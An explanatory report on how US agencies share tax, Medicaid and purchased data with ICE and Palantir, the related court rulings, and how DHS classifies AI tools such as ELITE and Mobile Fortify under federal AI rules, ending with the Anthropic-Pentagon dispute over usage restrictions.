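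Congress could decide by law whether federal agencies may buy data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. Two bills from 2023, the Government Surveillance Reform Act and the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act, would have banned such purchases, but neither became law in that Congress. In April 2024 the House passed a narrower bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but the Senate didn't vote on it. Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so anyone checking for a newer version should search Congress.gov by title instead of by the old bill number. Montana passed a law in 2025 restricting such purchases by state and local agencies.

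Courts have few chances to decide the question, because defendants may never learn that police used bought data. The Texas Observer contacted 80 public defender offices and a network of more than 60 immigration lawyers, and none could cite a court record that mentioned Tangles. The incident report in the Goliad County case didn't mention Webloc either, only that the sheriff's office had worked with an analyst from Homeland Security Investigations.

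## Following government records from one agency to another and to a contractor

ICE can get some personal information from other government agencies instead of buying it. Those agencies hold the addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth that people gave them to file a tax return or get health insurance. Because sharing these records involves no purchase, the transfers don't appear in spending data, and most of what the public knows about them comes from lawsuits.

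### The records a transfer leaves

Tracing a transfer starts with the law that permits it. Immigration law broadly requires agencies to give DHS information about noncitizens' identity and location on request. Section 6103 of the tax code, by contrast, makes tax information confidential, with listed exceptions that carry conditions.

The agencies then usually sign an agreement about who can ask for records and why. They may also have to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A letter to Palantir on the Senate Finance Committee's website (2025) explains that under the Privacy Act of 1974 agencies must publish each "routine use" of the personal information they hold. They must also sign a matching agreement before sharing data for computer matching. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so these steps may not apply to other immigrants'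 records.

A transfer of records between agencies rarely produces a public document. The number of people whose records were shared and the types of data involved tend to come out later, in officials' sworn statements. A contractor's access is even harder to trace, because a contract can show that a company runs a system without showing which files its staff have opened.

| Stage | Tax records | Medicaid records |
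|---|---|---|
| Law | An exception in section 6103 for criminal investigations | Immigration and homeland security laws on DHS access to other agencies' records |
| Agreement | April 2025 | July 2025 |
| Where the rules became public | Court filings | Federal Register notice of November 2025, and court filings |
| Transfer | 47,289 addresses in summer 2025 | Several files, including one on millions of people in January 2026 |
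| Contractor's access | None in the court records described here | Palantir, which states disclosed in July 2026 |

A freedom-of-information request is another way to get these documents, but it can be slow. The National Health Law Program (2026), a US advocacy group, went to court in April to get records of the Medicaid sharing.

### The March 2025 executive order

On 20 March 2025, in *Executive Order 14243*, President Trump told agency heads to give designated federal officials "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records". The order also calls for the "consolidation" of records between agencies and demands "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money, including data in outside companies' databases. Agencies had 30 days to change or cancel any guidance that hindered this sharing.

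The order's stated purpose is to find waste, fraud and abuse, and it doesn't mention immigration, Palantir or a central database. It applies only as far as the law allows, so it can remove an agency's own guidance but can't override section 6103 or any other statute. When CMS later defended sharing Medicaid data with ICE, it relied on immigration and homeland security statutes. The order is therefore good evidence of what the administration wanted, but it doesn't show that a particular transfer took place or was lawful.

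*H.R. 6749*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in December 2025, would write the order into statute, which a later president couldn't revoke alone.

### How 1.28 million names led to 47,289 addresses

The IRS and ICE signed their data-sharing agreement in April 2025, and the acting IRS commissioner, Melanie Krause, resigned in protest, according to *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (Bramwell, 2026). The agreement relies on an exception for criminal investigations unrelated to tax, which doesn't cover most deportation cases because they are civil.

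That summer, ICE sent the IRS a file listing about 1.28 million people and asked for each person's last known address. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) gives the figures for what happened next.

| Group | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People in ICE's file | About 1.28 million | |
| Addresses the IRS disclosed | 47,289 | 3.7% of ICE's file |
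| Disclosures based on a name and taxpayer number, with no check of ICE's address | 42,695 | 90.3% of disclosures |
| Disclosures where ICE's address may have been incomplete or insufficient (IRS estimate) | Fewer than about 2,365 | Under 5% of disclosures |

To use the exception, an agency must give the IRS the person's name and address. This requirement limits requests to people the agency has already identified. But in most cases the IRS compared only the name and Social Security number in ICE's file with its own records, and if they matched, it sent ICE the address it had. The address field in ICE's file only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number that could pass for a zip code.

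Some of ICE's entries lacked a street name or read "Unknown Address". In *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*, Shaw reports that Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly pointed out ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345" and still received an address.

The IRS admitted the problem to the courts in February 2026 and gave its estimate of less than 5%, which counted cases in which ICE's address looked defective. Later that month, Judge Kollar-Kotelly wrote that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", counting every case in which it sent an address without first checking that ICE had supplied one. Neither figure measures how many people ICE went on to find or arrest.

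The government called the flawed disclosures an "inadvertent misapplication" of its policy. That could explain why nobody noticed the entries marked "Unknown Address", but it is a weaker explanation for the other disclosures, because the IRS designed its matching procedure to work without checking the address.

The tax code also limits disclosure to staff "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, but the government told the court that a single ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 responses. Its lawyers argued that someone could be directly engaged in an investigation that begins with a broad look at agency data. Kollar-Kotelly disagreed, ruling that merely relaying the information to colleagues doesn't count as direct engagement.

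### Why the two appeals rulings don't conflict

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government in February 2026 and against it in September. The two rulings decided different questions, and someone who read news stories about only one of them could wrongly conclude that the court had allowed or banned the sharing altogether.

The February case, brought by Centro de Trabajadores Unidos and other groups, challenged the written agreement. The court found that the tax code probably lets the IRS disclose an address in response to a complete request, even if the address is all the agency wants. It also found that the agreement only restated existing duties, so the groups couldn't challenge it as a final decision by the agency. By then the IRS had admitted its errors, but the court noted that it was not reviewing how the IRS had carried out the agreement.

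That was the subject of the September case, *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS*. The court found that the IRS's procedure departed from the agreement and probably broke the law, because it didn't require ICE to supply an address and didn't limit who received the data. Public Citizen, a consumer group that took part in the February case, says ICE could also leave out why the information was relevant to an investigation.

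Judge Patricia Millett joined the February opinion and, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*, also heard the second appeal. The September decision was unanimous, so at least one judge saw no contradiction between the two rulings.

Together, the rulings allow the IRS to give ICE the address of someone under criminal investigation if the request meets every condition, but not to process a bulk file that omits the required details. The IRS must also notify the district court before it discloses more, though it can do so under seal to protect an investigation. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) reports that the judges called the government's complaint about this order "weak sauce" and warned that officials who wilfully and illegally disclose tax information face civil and criminal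 penalties.

The IRS had already sent 47,289 addresses, which a block on further sharing would not retrieve. In February 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts addressed those by barring ICE and DHS from viewing or using tax information they had received under the agreement. The government appealed. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that, at an October hearing, the appeals judges suggested the government's reading of the law could expose nearly anyone's tax returns. Judges' questions at a hearing are only a rough guide to how they will rule.

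The Treasury's inspector general for tax also concluded that the agreement didn't meet requirements for keeping taxpayer data confidential, according to Law360's *IRS-ICE Data Sharing Deal Lacked Safeguards, TIGTA Says*.

### The Medicaid ruling of December 2025

States run Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and send data to CMS. According to the states, CMS secretly gave some of this data to DHS in June 2025. In July, CMS signed an agreement that gave ICE access to databases covering more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. The Clearinghouse also collects the main court papers, and the quickest way to find the rest is to search for the case number, 3:25-cv-05536.

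Twenty-two states eventually joined the lawsuit. Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the sharing in August 2025 because the agencies had dropped a long-standing policy without properly considering the consequences, though he didn't think such sharing was always illegal. On 29 December, after the agencies had published their reasons, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) allowed a limited version. Chhabria wrote that the agencies' documents were "hardly masterpieces" but met the legal standard.

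For the 22 states, the order lets CMS share only citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid ID, and only for people who are not lawfully living in the United States. If CMS can't separate their data from other people's, it can't share any of it. ICE can't use data outside these limits, including data it already had. The order doesn't cover the other states.

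### Three improper transfers

CMS broke the limits nine days later. A letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) describes three transfers that the government has since admitted were improper.

| Date in 2026 | What CMS sent to ICE | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | A spreadsheet covering millions of people | It included people living lawfully in the 22 states |
| 19 January | Records of 5,948 refugees in Minnesota | It included about 50 US citizens or nationals, and refugees whom the order protected |
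| 9 June | The 7 January spreadsheet again | CMS sent it by mistake while sharing data from other states |

The first transfer took place on 7 January, and the government admitted it in court papers in April. The letter mistakenly gives 7 January as the date CMS "conceded" the transfer.

A government lawyer told the states that CMS had sent data on people its database listed as "non-citizens", which may explain why the first file was so large. This group was much broader than the order allowed, because many noncitizens live in the country lawfully, for example with green cards or visas.

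The states spent more than two months trying to find out what CMS had shared. Their emails with the government appear in the State of California's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026). On 20 February, the government's lawyer wrote that ICE had not "ingested" the data into any system its officers use, and that he had asked ICE to quarantine it. On 13 March, he wrote that the data was still outside ICE's enforcement databases. Shortly before the states went back to court on 26 March, the government said ICE would delete the data.

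Adlin (2026) reported in *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* that the government agreed at a 30 April hearing to stop using the 22 states' data until the judge clarified his order. Chhabria formally paused the sharing in late May. CMS sent the spreadsheet again about two weeks later.

### The copy that reached Palantir

On 16 July, the states revealed in a court filing that ICE had shared the January data with Palantir, according to LAist's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). The states had asked what officials had done to ensure that contractors deleted the data. The government answered that ICE had shared it in a Microsoft Teams chat and that it was no longer there. The government also provided a redacted transcript in which ICE staff appear to ask Palantir to delete the file. Palantir confirmed that the dataset "was purged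 pursuant to government instruction".

Both the government and the company have therefore documented the transfer to Palantir. The public accounts don't explain why ICE sent the file. ICE had begun converting the spreadsheet into a format its enforcement systems could use and may have wanted Palantir's help, but that motive is an inference.

The lawyer's assurances in February and March could still have been accurate, because a file in a chat or a copy on an employee's computer is not in an enforcement database. But the states had also asked for confirmation that no part of DHS would access the data, and they couldn't tell from an answer about databases whether anyone had passed it to a contractor. In their March motion, they asked the court to make the government disclose how DHS's contractors had used the data.

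The government's attempts to delete the data were also incomplete. After CMS sent the file again in June, ICE said it had deleted the new copy and had not used it for law enforcement. A day after the deletion, a broader search found that about six users still had copies from January. Alberto Briseno, a section chief in ICE's investigations branch, told the court that he knew of no others, but he described "technological difficulties" in confirming that ICE had found every version of the file.

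On 3 September, Judge Chhabria ruled that ICE can't have the Medicaid data of people with valid visas, Becker's reports in *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. The government wanted data on a wider group, potentially everyone without permanent status. Chhabria doubted that the group should include people with temporary protection from deportation, saying, "They are here lawfully."

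The judge told the two sides to agree on the exact limits, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*. They do not appear to have announced an agreement since. The December 2025 limits remain the starting point. Anyone describing the current position should check the docket for a newer order and the status of the May pause.

In a separate case, however, a New York judge refused to block a plan to give DHS and other agencies data about people who receive other federal aid, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*. The judge found that the non-profits challenging the plan had not shown it would cause irreparable harm.

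### Is Palantir building one database of Americans?

The claim spread in May 2025, when the New York Times reported that the Trump administration had chosen Palantir to compile data on Americans. On 17 June, Senator Ron Wyden, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and eight other Democrats wrote to Palantir about a "government-wide, searchable 'mega-database'". Their letter relies on press reports and the March executive order.

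The letter combines two claims. The first, from press reports, is that Palantir employees were helping the IRS build a single searchable database of taxpayer records. Joining the records within the agency would not necessarily break the law, because IRS staff can lawfully use them to administer taxes. The second claim is that agencies across the government would be able to search the data. The letter presents this as a prediction, saying the IRS data "will likely be shared", and elsewhere calls the database "potential".

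Palantir rejects the idea, as its March 2026 letter to EFF made clear, because separate contracts don't prove a joined system.

Court records since then support part of the critics' concern. The IRS and CMS gave ICE large amounts of data that people had provided for other reasons, and some of it reached Palantir. Markey and four other senators also list arrangements involving housing, air travel and a Department of Veterans Affairs database of non-citizen workers. Each gives immigration officers more information, but the records don't show that it all goes into one database, or that the database covers Americans in general.

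The way the Medicaid data moved is weak evidence against a single system. If ICE could already search CMS's records through a shared Palantir database, CMS would have had little reason to send a spreadsheet, and ICE little reason to pass it on in a chat. But one office may not know what another can access, and agencies could have built such a system since.

Documents show that agencies are sharing more personal data with ICE and that Palantir has handled some of it. The larger claim, that Palantir is building a master database of Americans, is so far unproven. A signed matching agreement, the statement of work for Palantir's IRS contract, or logs of searches across agencies could provide evidence for it. EFF has a narrower concern, that ICE could search many separate databases through one Palantir interface, which could happen without a master database.

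### Who controls the data

Palantir told NPR that its customers "control their own data and manage access to that data". The company said its staff see a customer's data only to help integrate and analyse it, not to store it or use it for Palantir's own purposes.

The Medicaid records are consistent with much of this. CMS chose what to send, and ICE decided to share it with Palantir and later told the company to delete it. Nothing in the public record suggests that Palantir used the data for itself or knew that CMS had broken a court order. The claim that its staff don't store data is harder to check, because Palantir hasn't said where it kept the file before deleting it or for how long.

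But "the customer" here was ICE, which had no right to much of the data. The patients and the states that had collected their data were not Palantir's customers and had no say in the decision. Palantir's argument that it follows its customer's instructions doesn't show that ICE had a right to give them.

Most of the responsibility for the Medicaid transfers lies with the agencies. The court's order restricts CMS, ICE and their parent departments, and does not name Palantir. Contractors also have duties, and the Privacy Act's criminal provisions apply to them and their employees. It would be reasonable to expect Palantir to ask where a file on millions of patients came from, particularly since the company says it assesses risks when designing workflows with customers. The public record doesn't show whether it asked.

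ICE's control was also weaker in practice than Palantir's statement implies. ICE had the authority to order every copy deleted but couldn't be sure where the copies were, because anyone who receives a spreadsheet can duplicate it and save it under a new name. If ICE had looked up individual people in a system that CMS ran, CMS could have logged each search and cut off access, and there would have been fewer files to track down.

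The evidence that Palantir deleted its copy is the company's statement and the chat transcript. They make it likely that it did, but neither is an independent check. A stronger record would list the accounts and devices that had held the file and the results of searching each one. The senators also asked DHS to confirm whether ICE had deleted any watch-list entries or intelligence products based on the data, since those could remain after all the spreadsheets were deleted.

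## Finding the AI inside a system and how the agency classed it

Officers rely on software to sort millions of address records and case files, and AI now does part of that sorting. The best public record of where AI is used this way is the AI use case inventory, which most US federal agencies must publish every year. Each entry describes one use of AI and states whether the agency considers it "high-impact". That decision determines whether the agency has to test the AI, monitor it and let people appeal.

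The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the rules for these inventories. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), the Defense Department and intelligence agencies don't have to publish an inventory, and other agencies leave out AI in national security systems. Agencies can withhold details the law lets them keep secret, but they can't withhold an entry to avoid embarrassment.

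DHS listed 238 AI uses in January 2026. According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), 86 of them were in law enforcement, and ICE's total had nearly doubled in a year. Inventories can be incomplete. In February 2025, the DHS inspector general reported that the department had initially left 66 uses out of its inventory, including ICE's facial recognition system.

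### Reading ELITE's entry

DHS lists Palantir's ELITE tool as *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*. That title leaves out the acronym and the words "for Enforcement", so searching the vendor column for "Palantir" is safer.

| Field | What DHS entered for ELITE | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Extracting addresses from documents such as warrants and rap sheets (criminal records) | The job ICE wanted AI to do, which may be a small part of the product |
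| Output | "Enriched leads" that include the extracted addresses | What officers receive from the AI |
| Vendor | Palantir | The seller, which may not have developed the model |
| Model | Commercially available large language models, with no names | Identifying the developer takes another record |
| Data | ICE records, including its Enforcement Integrated Database | What the AI reads in use; DHS says ICE data played no part in training |
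| Stage and date | Deployed, 7 June 2025 | In operation, according to DHS |
| Impact class | Presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact | DHS set aside a presumption |
| Justification | The output is limited to addresses, and officers check it before acting | The argument to test |

An agency can list an AI use as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. The stage matters because small, short pilots can be exempt from the safeguards for high-impact AI. In its March 2026 letter to EFF, Palantir described ELITE as part of a "pilot project", while DHS lists it as deployed. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a company can deliver working software under a pilot contract.

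Agencies also revise their inventories. FedScoop reports that in a 2026 revision, ICE moved a translation tool from pre-deployment to deployed and gave June 2025 as its start date. Anyone who cites an entry should therefore give the date of the version and check for a newer one.

### The high-impact test

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) defines AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health, safety, and access to jobs, housing or government services.

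OMB presumes that some uses meet this test. In law enforcement, they include identifying criminal suspects, tracking people's physical location, monitoring social media and recognising faces. DHS doesn't state which category covers ELITE, but identifying suspects and tracking people's location are the most likely.

An official who wants to set the presumption aside must explain in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer why the use doesn't meet the definition. The Chief AI Officer can overrule the official at any time and must give OMB the document on request, but nobody outside the agency has to approve the decision. The agency must also publish a summary of the determination and the reasons for it. The full document may contain more than the paragraph in the inventory, so it is worth requesting under the Freedom of Information Act.

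If a use is high-impact, the agency must:

- test it before deployment in a way that reflects real use;
- assess its likely effects, including on privacy and civil rights, and have someone in the agency who didn't help develop it review the assessment;
- monitor it for errors and harm;
- train the people who use it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer affected people a timely human review and an appeal, where appropriate;
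- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these safeguards in place and must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. A Chief AI Officer can waive a safeguard that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. OMB doesn't require these safeguards for a use the agency has determined is not high-impact.

In *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, Hendrix (2026) counted 55 DHS AI uses classed as high-impact, 134 classed as not high-impact, and 49, including ELITE, that were presumed high-impact but determined not to be. If none of the 134 fall within OMB's presumed high-impact categories, the presumption applied to at most 104 uses (55 plus 49). DHS set it aside for 49, or at least 47% of the uses where it applied.

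Hendrix also found that the risk management fields were more than 80% empty. Much of that gap follows from the classifications, because OMB requires those fields only for deployed, high-impact uses. An agency therefore has less to disclose about a tool it decides isn't high-impact. The 183 uses that DHS doesn't class as high-impact make up 77% of the inventory.

### What officers see in ELITE

The inventory describes a tool for reading addresses, but the user guide that 404 Media obtained describes a much larger product for "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets through advanced analytics". According to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, officers can open a map of people ICE may want to detain, filter it by criteria such as criminality, and draw a shape around an area to see everyone listed there. They can also search for as many as 50 people at once.

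Selecting someone brings up a dossier with their name, photograph, date of birth, immigration number and address. ELITE shows where the address came from and gives it a confidence score out of 100, such as 98.95 or 77.25 in the guide's examples. The sources include US Citizenship and Immigration Services and the Department of Health and Human Services, one of whose agencies improperly sent Medicaid data to ICE.

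A deportation officer identified as JB described ELITE under oath in December 2025, in a case about an October raid in Woodburn, Oregon. JB said it shows "how many people are living in this area" and how likely they are to be there. JB said officers would go to a denser area rather than a house with one pin and a 10% likelihood that the person lived there.

The judge's February 2026 opinion cited testimony that ELITE's leads were generally "not accurate", according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. ELITE's map showed people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean little more than past contact with immigration authorities, so it could include lawful immigrants who had become citizens.

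Palantir told EFF that ELITE's purpose is to find specific people, while JB testified about how officers used it. Both accounts could be true, because a map built to find individuals also shows where many of them live close together.

### How the choice of unit decides the class

DHS assessed the AI that extracts addresses, and OMB's rules give it some grounds for this because the rules apply to functions that use or rely on AI "rather than to the entirety of an information system". Without that limit, one minor AI feature could bring a whole case management system under the rules.

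But there is more than one way to draw the line around ELITE's AI:

| Unit | Output | Decision it could affect | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address extraction | An address from a warrant | Which address to put in a file | Not high-impact, if officers check the warrant |
| Enriched lead | A person and a probable address | Whether to send officers there | Depends on how much officers rely on the address |
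| Map, dossier and score | An area with many possible targets | Where to send a team | High-impact, if these functions rely on AI |

DHS's entry uses two of these units. It lists the output as "enriched leads", but the justification describes it as "limited to normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format. The second description is easier to defend, because an address alone seems less likely to be the basis for an arrest than a lead that connects it to a person.

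The confidence score, a measure of how far an officer should trust an address, may be outside the inventory. OMB's definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people. According to the user guide, the score depends on where an address came from and how recent it is, so it could come from a simple formula, which wouldn't count as AI. If Palantir trained a model to produce the score, DHS's entry is incomplete, because it lists only language models that extract addresses. The public documents don't show which method Palantir used.

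The map is also hard to classify. Software can plot addresses without AI, but a map that displays AI-extracted addresses arguably relies on AI. DHS's narrow view is more convincing if those addresses are a small fraction of the total, but DHS hasn't published that fraction.

### Summaries of tips to ICE

DHS classes a second Palantir tool simply as not high-impact. The tool, *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, uses a large language model to summarize tips that people submit online, so analysts know roughly what a tip is about before they read it. It also helps them find urgent cases sooner. Hendrix reports that the tool can translate tips and uses commercially available models, which DHS doesn't name.

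An analyst who reads the whole tip can correct a bad summary. An urgent tip that the AI miscategorises is harder to catch, because it may sit unread while analysts deal with others. Errors in translated tips are also harder to catch, since an analyst who can't read the original language has only the AI's version. To test the tool, ICE could have people categorise a random sample of tips without seeing the AI's output, then compare the results.

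### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify lets officers use a phone to photograph a face or capture fingerprints and compare them with government records. In a leaked email, ICE told deportation staff to use it on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* (2025).

The app has two inventory entries because CBP runs the models and ICE uses the results. In ICE's entry, DHS names the Japanese company NEC as CBP's vendor and notes that ICE has no direct contract with the company. A search of ICE's contracts alone would miss NEC.

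ICE's entry dates the app to 20 May 2025 but lists both pre-deployment testing and the impact assessment as in progress, so officers were using the app before ICE had finished testing it. This wasn't necessarily a breach, because the deadline for the safeguards hadn't passed when DHS published the inventory in January 2026. The entry includes the risk fields, which suggests that DHS classed the app as high-impact.

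During the Woodburn raid, an officer used Mobile Fortify on a woman identified in court papers as M-J-M-A-. The app returned a "similar person", and the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned someone else. Hendrix describes this as two misidentifications and notes that ICE has called the app's results "definitive". At least one result was wrong, and the court found that an image search couldn't establish who someone was.

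Human review protects people only if officers act on their doubts about a result. In this case, a human reviewed the output and doubted it. ICE still transferred the woman to a detention facility in Tacoma, Washington, the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

### Does human review make ELITE low-impact?

DHS argues that officers validate ELITE's addresses and that enforcement decisions depend on a full investigation. According to Just Security, the department had similarly decided that earlier tools for translating and extracting information from emails and phones didn't affect people's rights because a human reviewed the output.

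Under OMB's rules, AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". Human review can support DHS's case that the AI is not high-impact only by showing that something other than the AI's output justifies the decision.

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) explains how to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, which consulted OMB on the memo. The memo covers only hiring, so it doesn't bind DHS here, but it interprets the same definition. Kupor calls the test "functional, not formal". The AI is a principal basis if an official merely approves its answer, but generally isn't if the official checks the original documents and reaches an independent conclusion.

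This reasoning partly supports DHS. Kupor considers AI that extracts facts from job applications to be generally not high-impact if an official reviews the applications, and ELITE's language models do a similar job with warrants. But Kupor also requires that the AI identify the document behind each result, that officials be able to open it, and that the agency check samples for accuracy. ELITE shows officers the source of an address, such as the agency that supplied it. DHS's entry doesn't mention sampling or state whether officers have to open the original document.

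The user guide tells officers to do "due diligence on each target to confirm removability". This means checking that the law allows ICE to deport the person, which doesn't establish where they live. ICE also pays private investigators to help verify addresses, but 404 Media doesn't report how many of ELITE's addresses the investigators have verified.

DHS's argument is weakest when officers use the map to choose an area. That choice can depend on dozens of pins, and nothing in the public record shows that anyone verifies them first. An officer may check each person's file carefully, but only after the team has arrived at the building.

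However, the Woodburn record doesn't prove that ELITE was a principal basis for M-J-M-A-'s arrest. JB suggested that officers had used it to generate leads, but the team also had intelligence from ICE's Portland office. ELITE may have influenced where the team went, but they followed and stopped the van because a licence plate check at the apartment complex showed that its registered owner was on a target list. They hadn't confirmed who was driving.

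### How a wrong address could travel

Suppose a recent arrest record lists two addresses, one for the man ICE is looking for and one for his sister. This example is invented, but its steps follow the inventory and the user guide.

1. The language model extracts the sister's address and puts it in the standard format.
2. ELITE adds the address to the man's lead. If it scores the address by source and date, a recent record from a trusted source gets a high score, even though the model chose the wrong line.
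3. An officer reviews the lead. The man's name, photograph and immigration number are all correct, so the officer would have to open the arrest record to find the mistake.
4. The officer shares the lead with another ICE office, as DHS says officers do.
5. Agents wait outside the sister's building and stop people who live there.

If agents discover the mistake, they can stop using the address. The public documents don't explain whether their correction would reach the other office or prevent the model from extracting the same address again.

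### Evidence that officers correct errors

An override rate, the share of AI results that officers reject or change, is ambiguous on its own. If officers change 10 of 1,000 addresses, the AI may be very accurate or the officers may be inattentive. An independent check of all 1,000 of the AI's addresses against the original documents would help show which. If the check found 10 errors, the officers might have caught them all, but if it found 50, they caught at most 20%.

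ICE would also need error rates for each source, because an outdated address from a government database and a misread warrant require different fixes. The testimony that ELITE's leads are generally "not accurate" doesn't separate these causes or give a rate.

The confidence scores should be tested separately. JB called the result "a probability", but a score of 77.25 can be read as a probability only if about 77% of addresses with similar scores turn out to be right. ICE could check this by comparing past scores with what officers found when they visited.

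Palantir says its platforms keep an "indelible audit log" of all interactions, so some of the necessary data should already exist. Depending on what the log records, it could show whether officers opened the original document before approving a lead and how often they changed an address. To find out whether the address was right, ICE would have to match the log with the results of visits.

ICE doesn't appear to have published override rates, error rates or logs for ELITE. Immigrant rights lawyers have sued for related records, including Palantir contracts and training material, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir's ELITE*. Training material could show what ICE tells officers to check, but not how often they check it.

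The Oregon case may produce more direct evidence. The court ordered the government to report every 30 days on warrantless immigration arrests in the state and to document the circumstances of each one. If those reports mention ELITE, they could show what else officers knew before an arrest. The government appealed the order in April 2026.

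## Finding the AI and cloud suppliers, and what their terms forbid

The suppliers of ELITE's unnamed language models matter because some AI and cloud companies' terms of use restrict surveillance.

### The layers under a contractor's product

In a product such as Palantir's, a cloud company usually provides the servers, an AI developer the model, the contractor the software that staff see, and the agency the data. The best-documented example is the arrangement that brought Anthropic's Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies, partly because it led to two lawsuits.

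| Layer | In this case | Records that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Partnership announcements, FedRAMP listings, server addresses |
| AI model | Claude | Partnership announcements, usage policies, AI use case inventories, court filings |
| Analysis software | Palantir's AI Platform | Contracts, statements of work |
| Agency data | Intelligence and other government files | Privacy assessments and sharing agreements, though rarely for classified work |

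In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with AWS to give US intelligence and defence agencies access to Claude within Palantir's products. Palantir became the Pentagon's main channel for using Claude, according to *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products* (Mathews, 2026). Karp said, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs" (large language models).

Security authorisations show what kinds of data a service may handle. In June 2025, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, authorised Claude at the highest levels for unclassified work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude was already in use on classified networks, so someone who checked only the FedRAMP listing would have missed its classified use. An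 authorisation also doesn't show that any agency has used the service.

Subcontractor lists are less reliable for finding AI suppliers. Main contractors must report many of their direct subcontracts, and USAspending publishes these reports, but the rule excludes general supply agreements that serve several contracts at once. A contractor's licence for an AI model could easily be one of these agreements.

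Court filings can fill some of these gaps. After President Trump banned Anthropic's products in February 2026, State Department staff received an internal message with instructions to cancel everything with the company and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). DHS leaders ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools. The order suggests that some DHS staff could access Claude, but not that Claude was one of the unnamed models in ELITE.

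A supplier's public usage policy is a poor guide to what a military customer may do. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's platform partners had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI also agreed to lift their ordinary guardrails for Pentagon work. To find the terms that apply, a researcher needs the contract, an excerpt published by one side, or a court's description of the terms.

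### Amazon and Google as investors and contractors

Amazon hosts Claude for the government and also invests in Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*, Amazon had committed $8 billion since 2023 when it agreed in 2026 to add up to $25 billion, most of it dependent on performance. Anthropic in turn pledged to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

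Google's parent company, Alphabet, held an estimated 14% of Anthropic before committing another $40 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Nearly half of Alphabet's $62.6 billion profit in the first quarter of 2026 came from increases in the value of its private holdings, mainly Anthropic.

Amazon and Google are also two of the four companies on the Pentagon's main shared cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. Both therefore had financial ties to each side during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Their investments in Anthropic don't show that they influenced its terms. Amazon has also invested $50 billion in OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

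### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic began discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement.

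On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Hegseth said that if it refused, he would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February.

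The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials should make these decisions, rather than AI companies. Voters choose the president and Congress, and Congress can change the law. Voters don't choose an AI company's managers, whose rules could change whenever the company's leadership does. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people should determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

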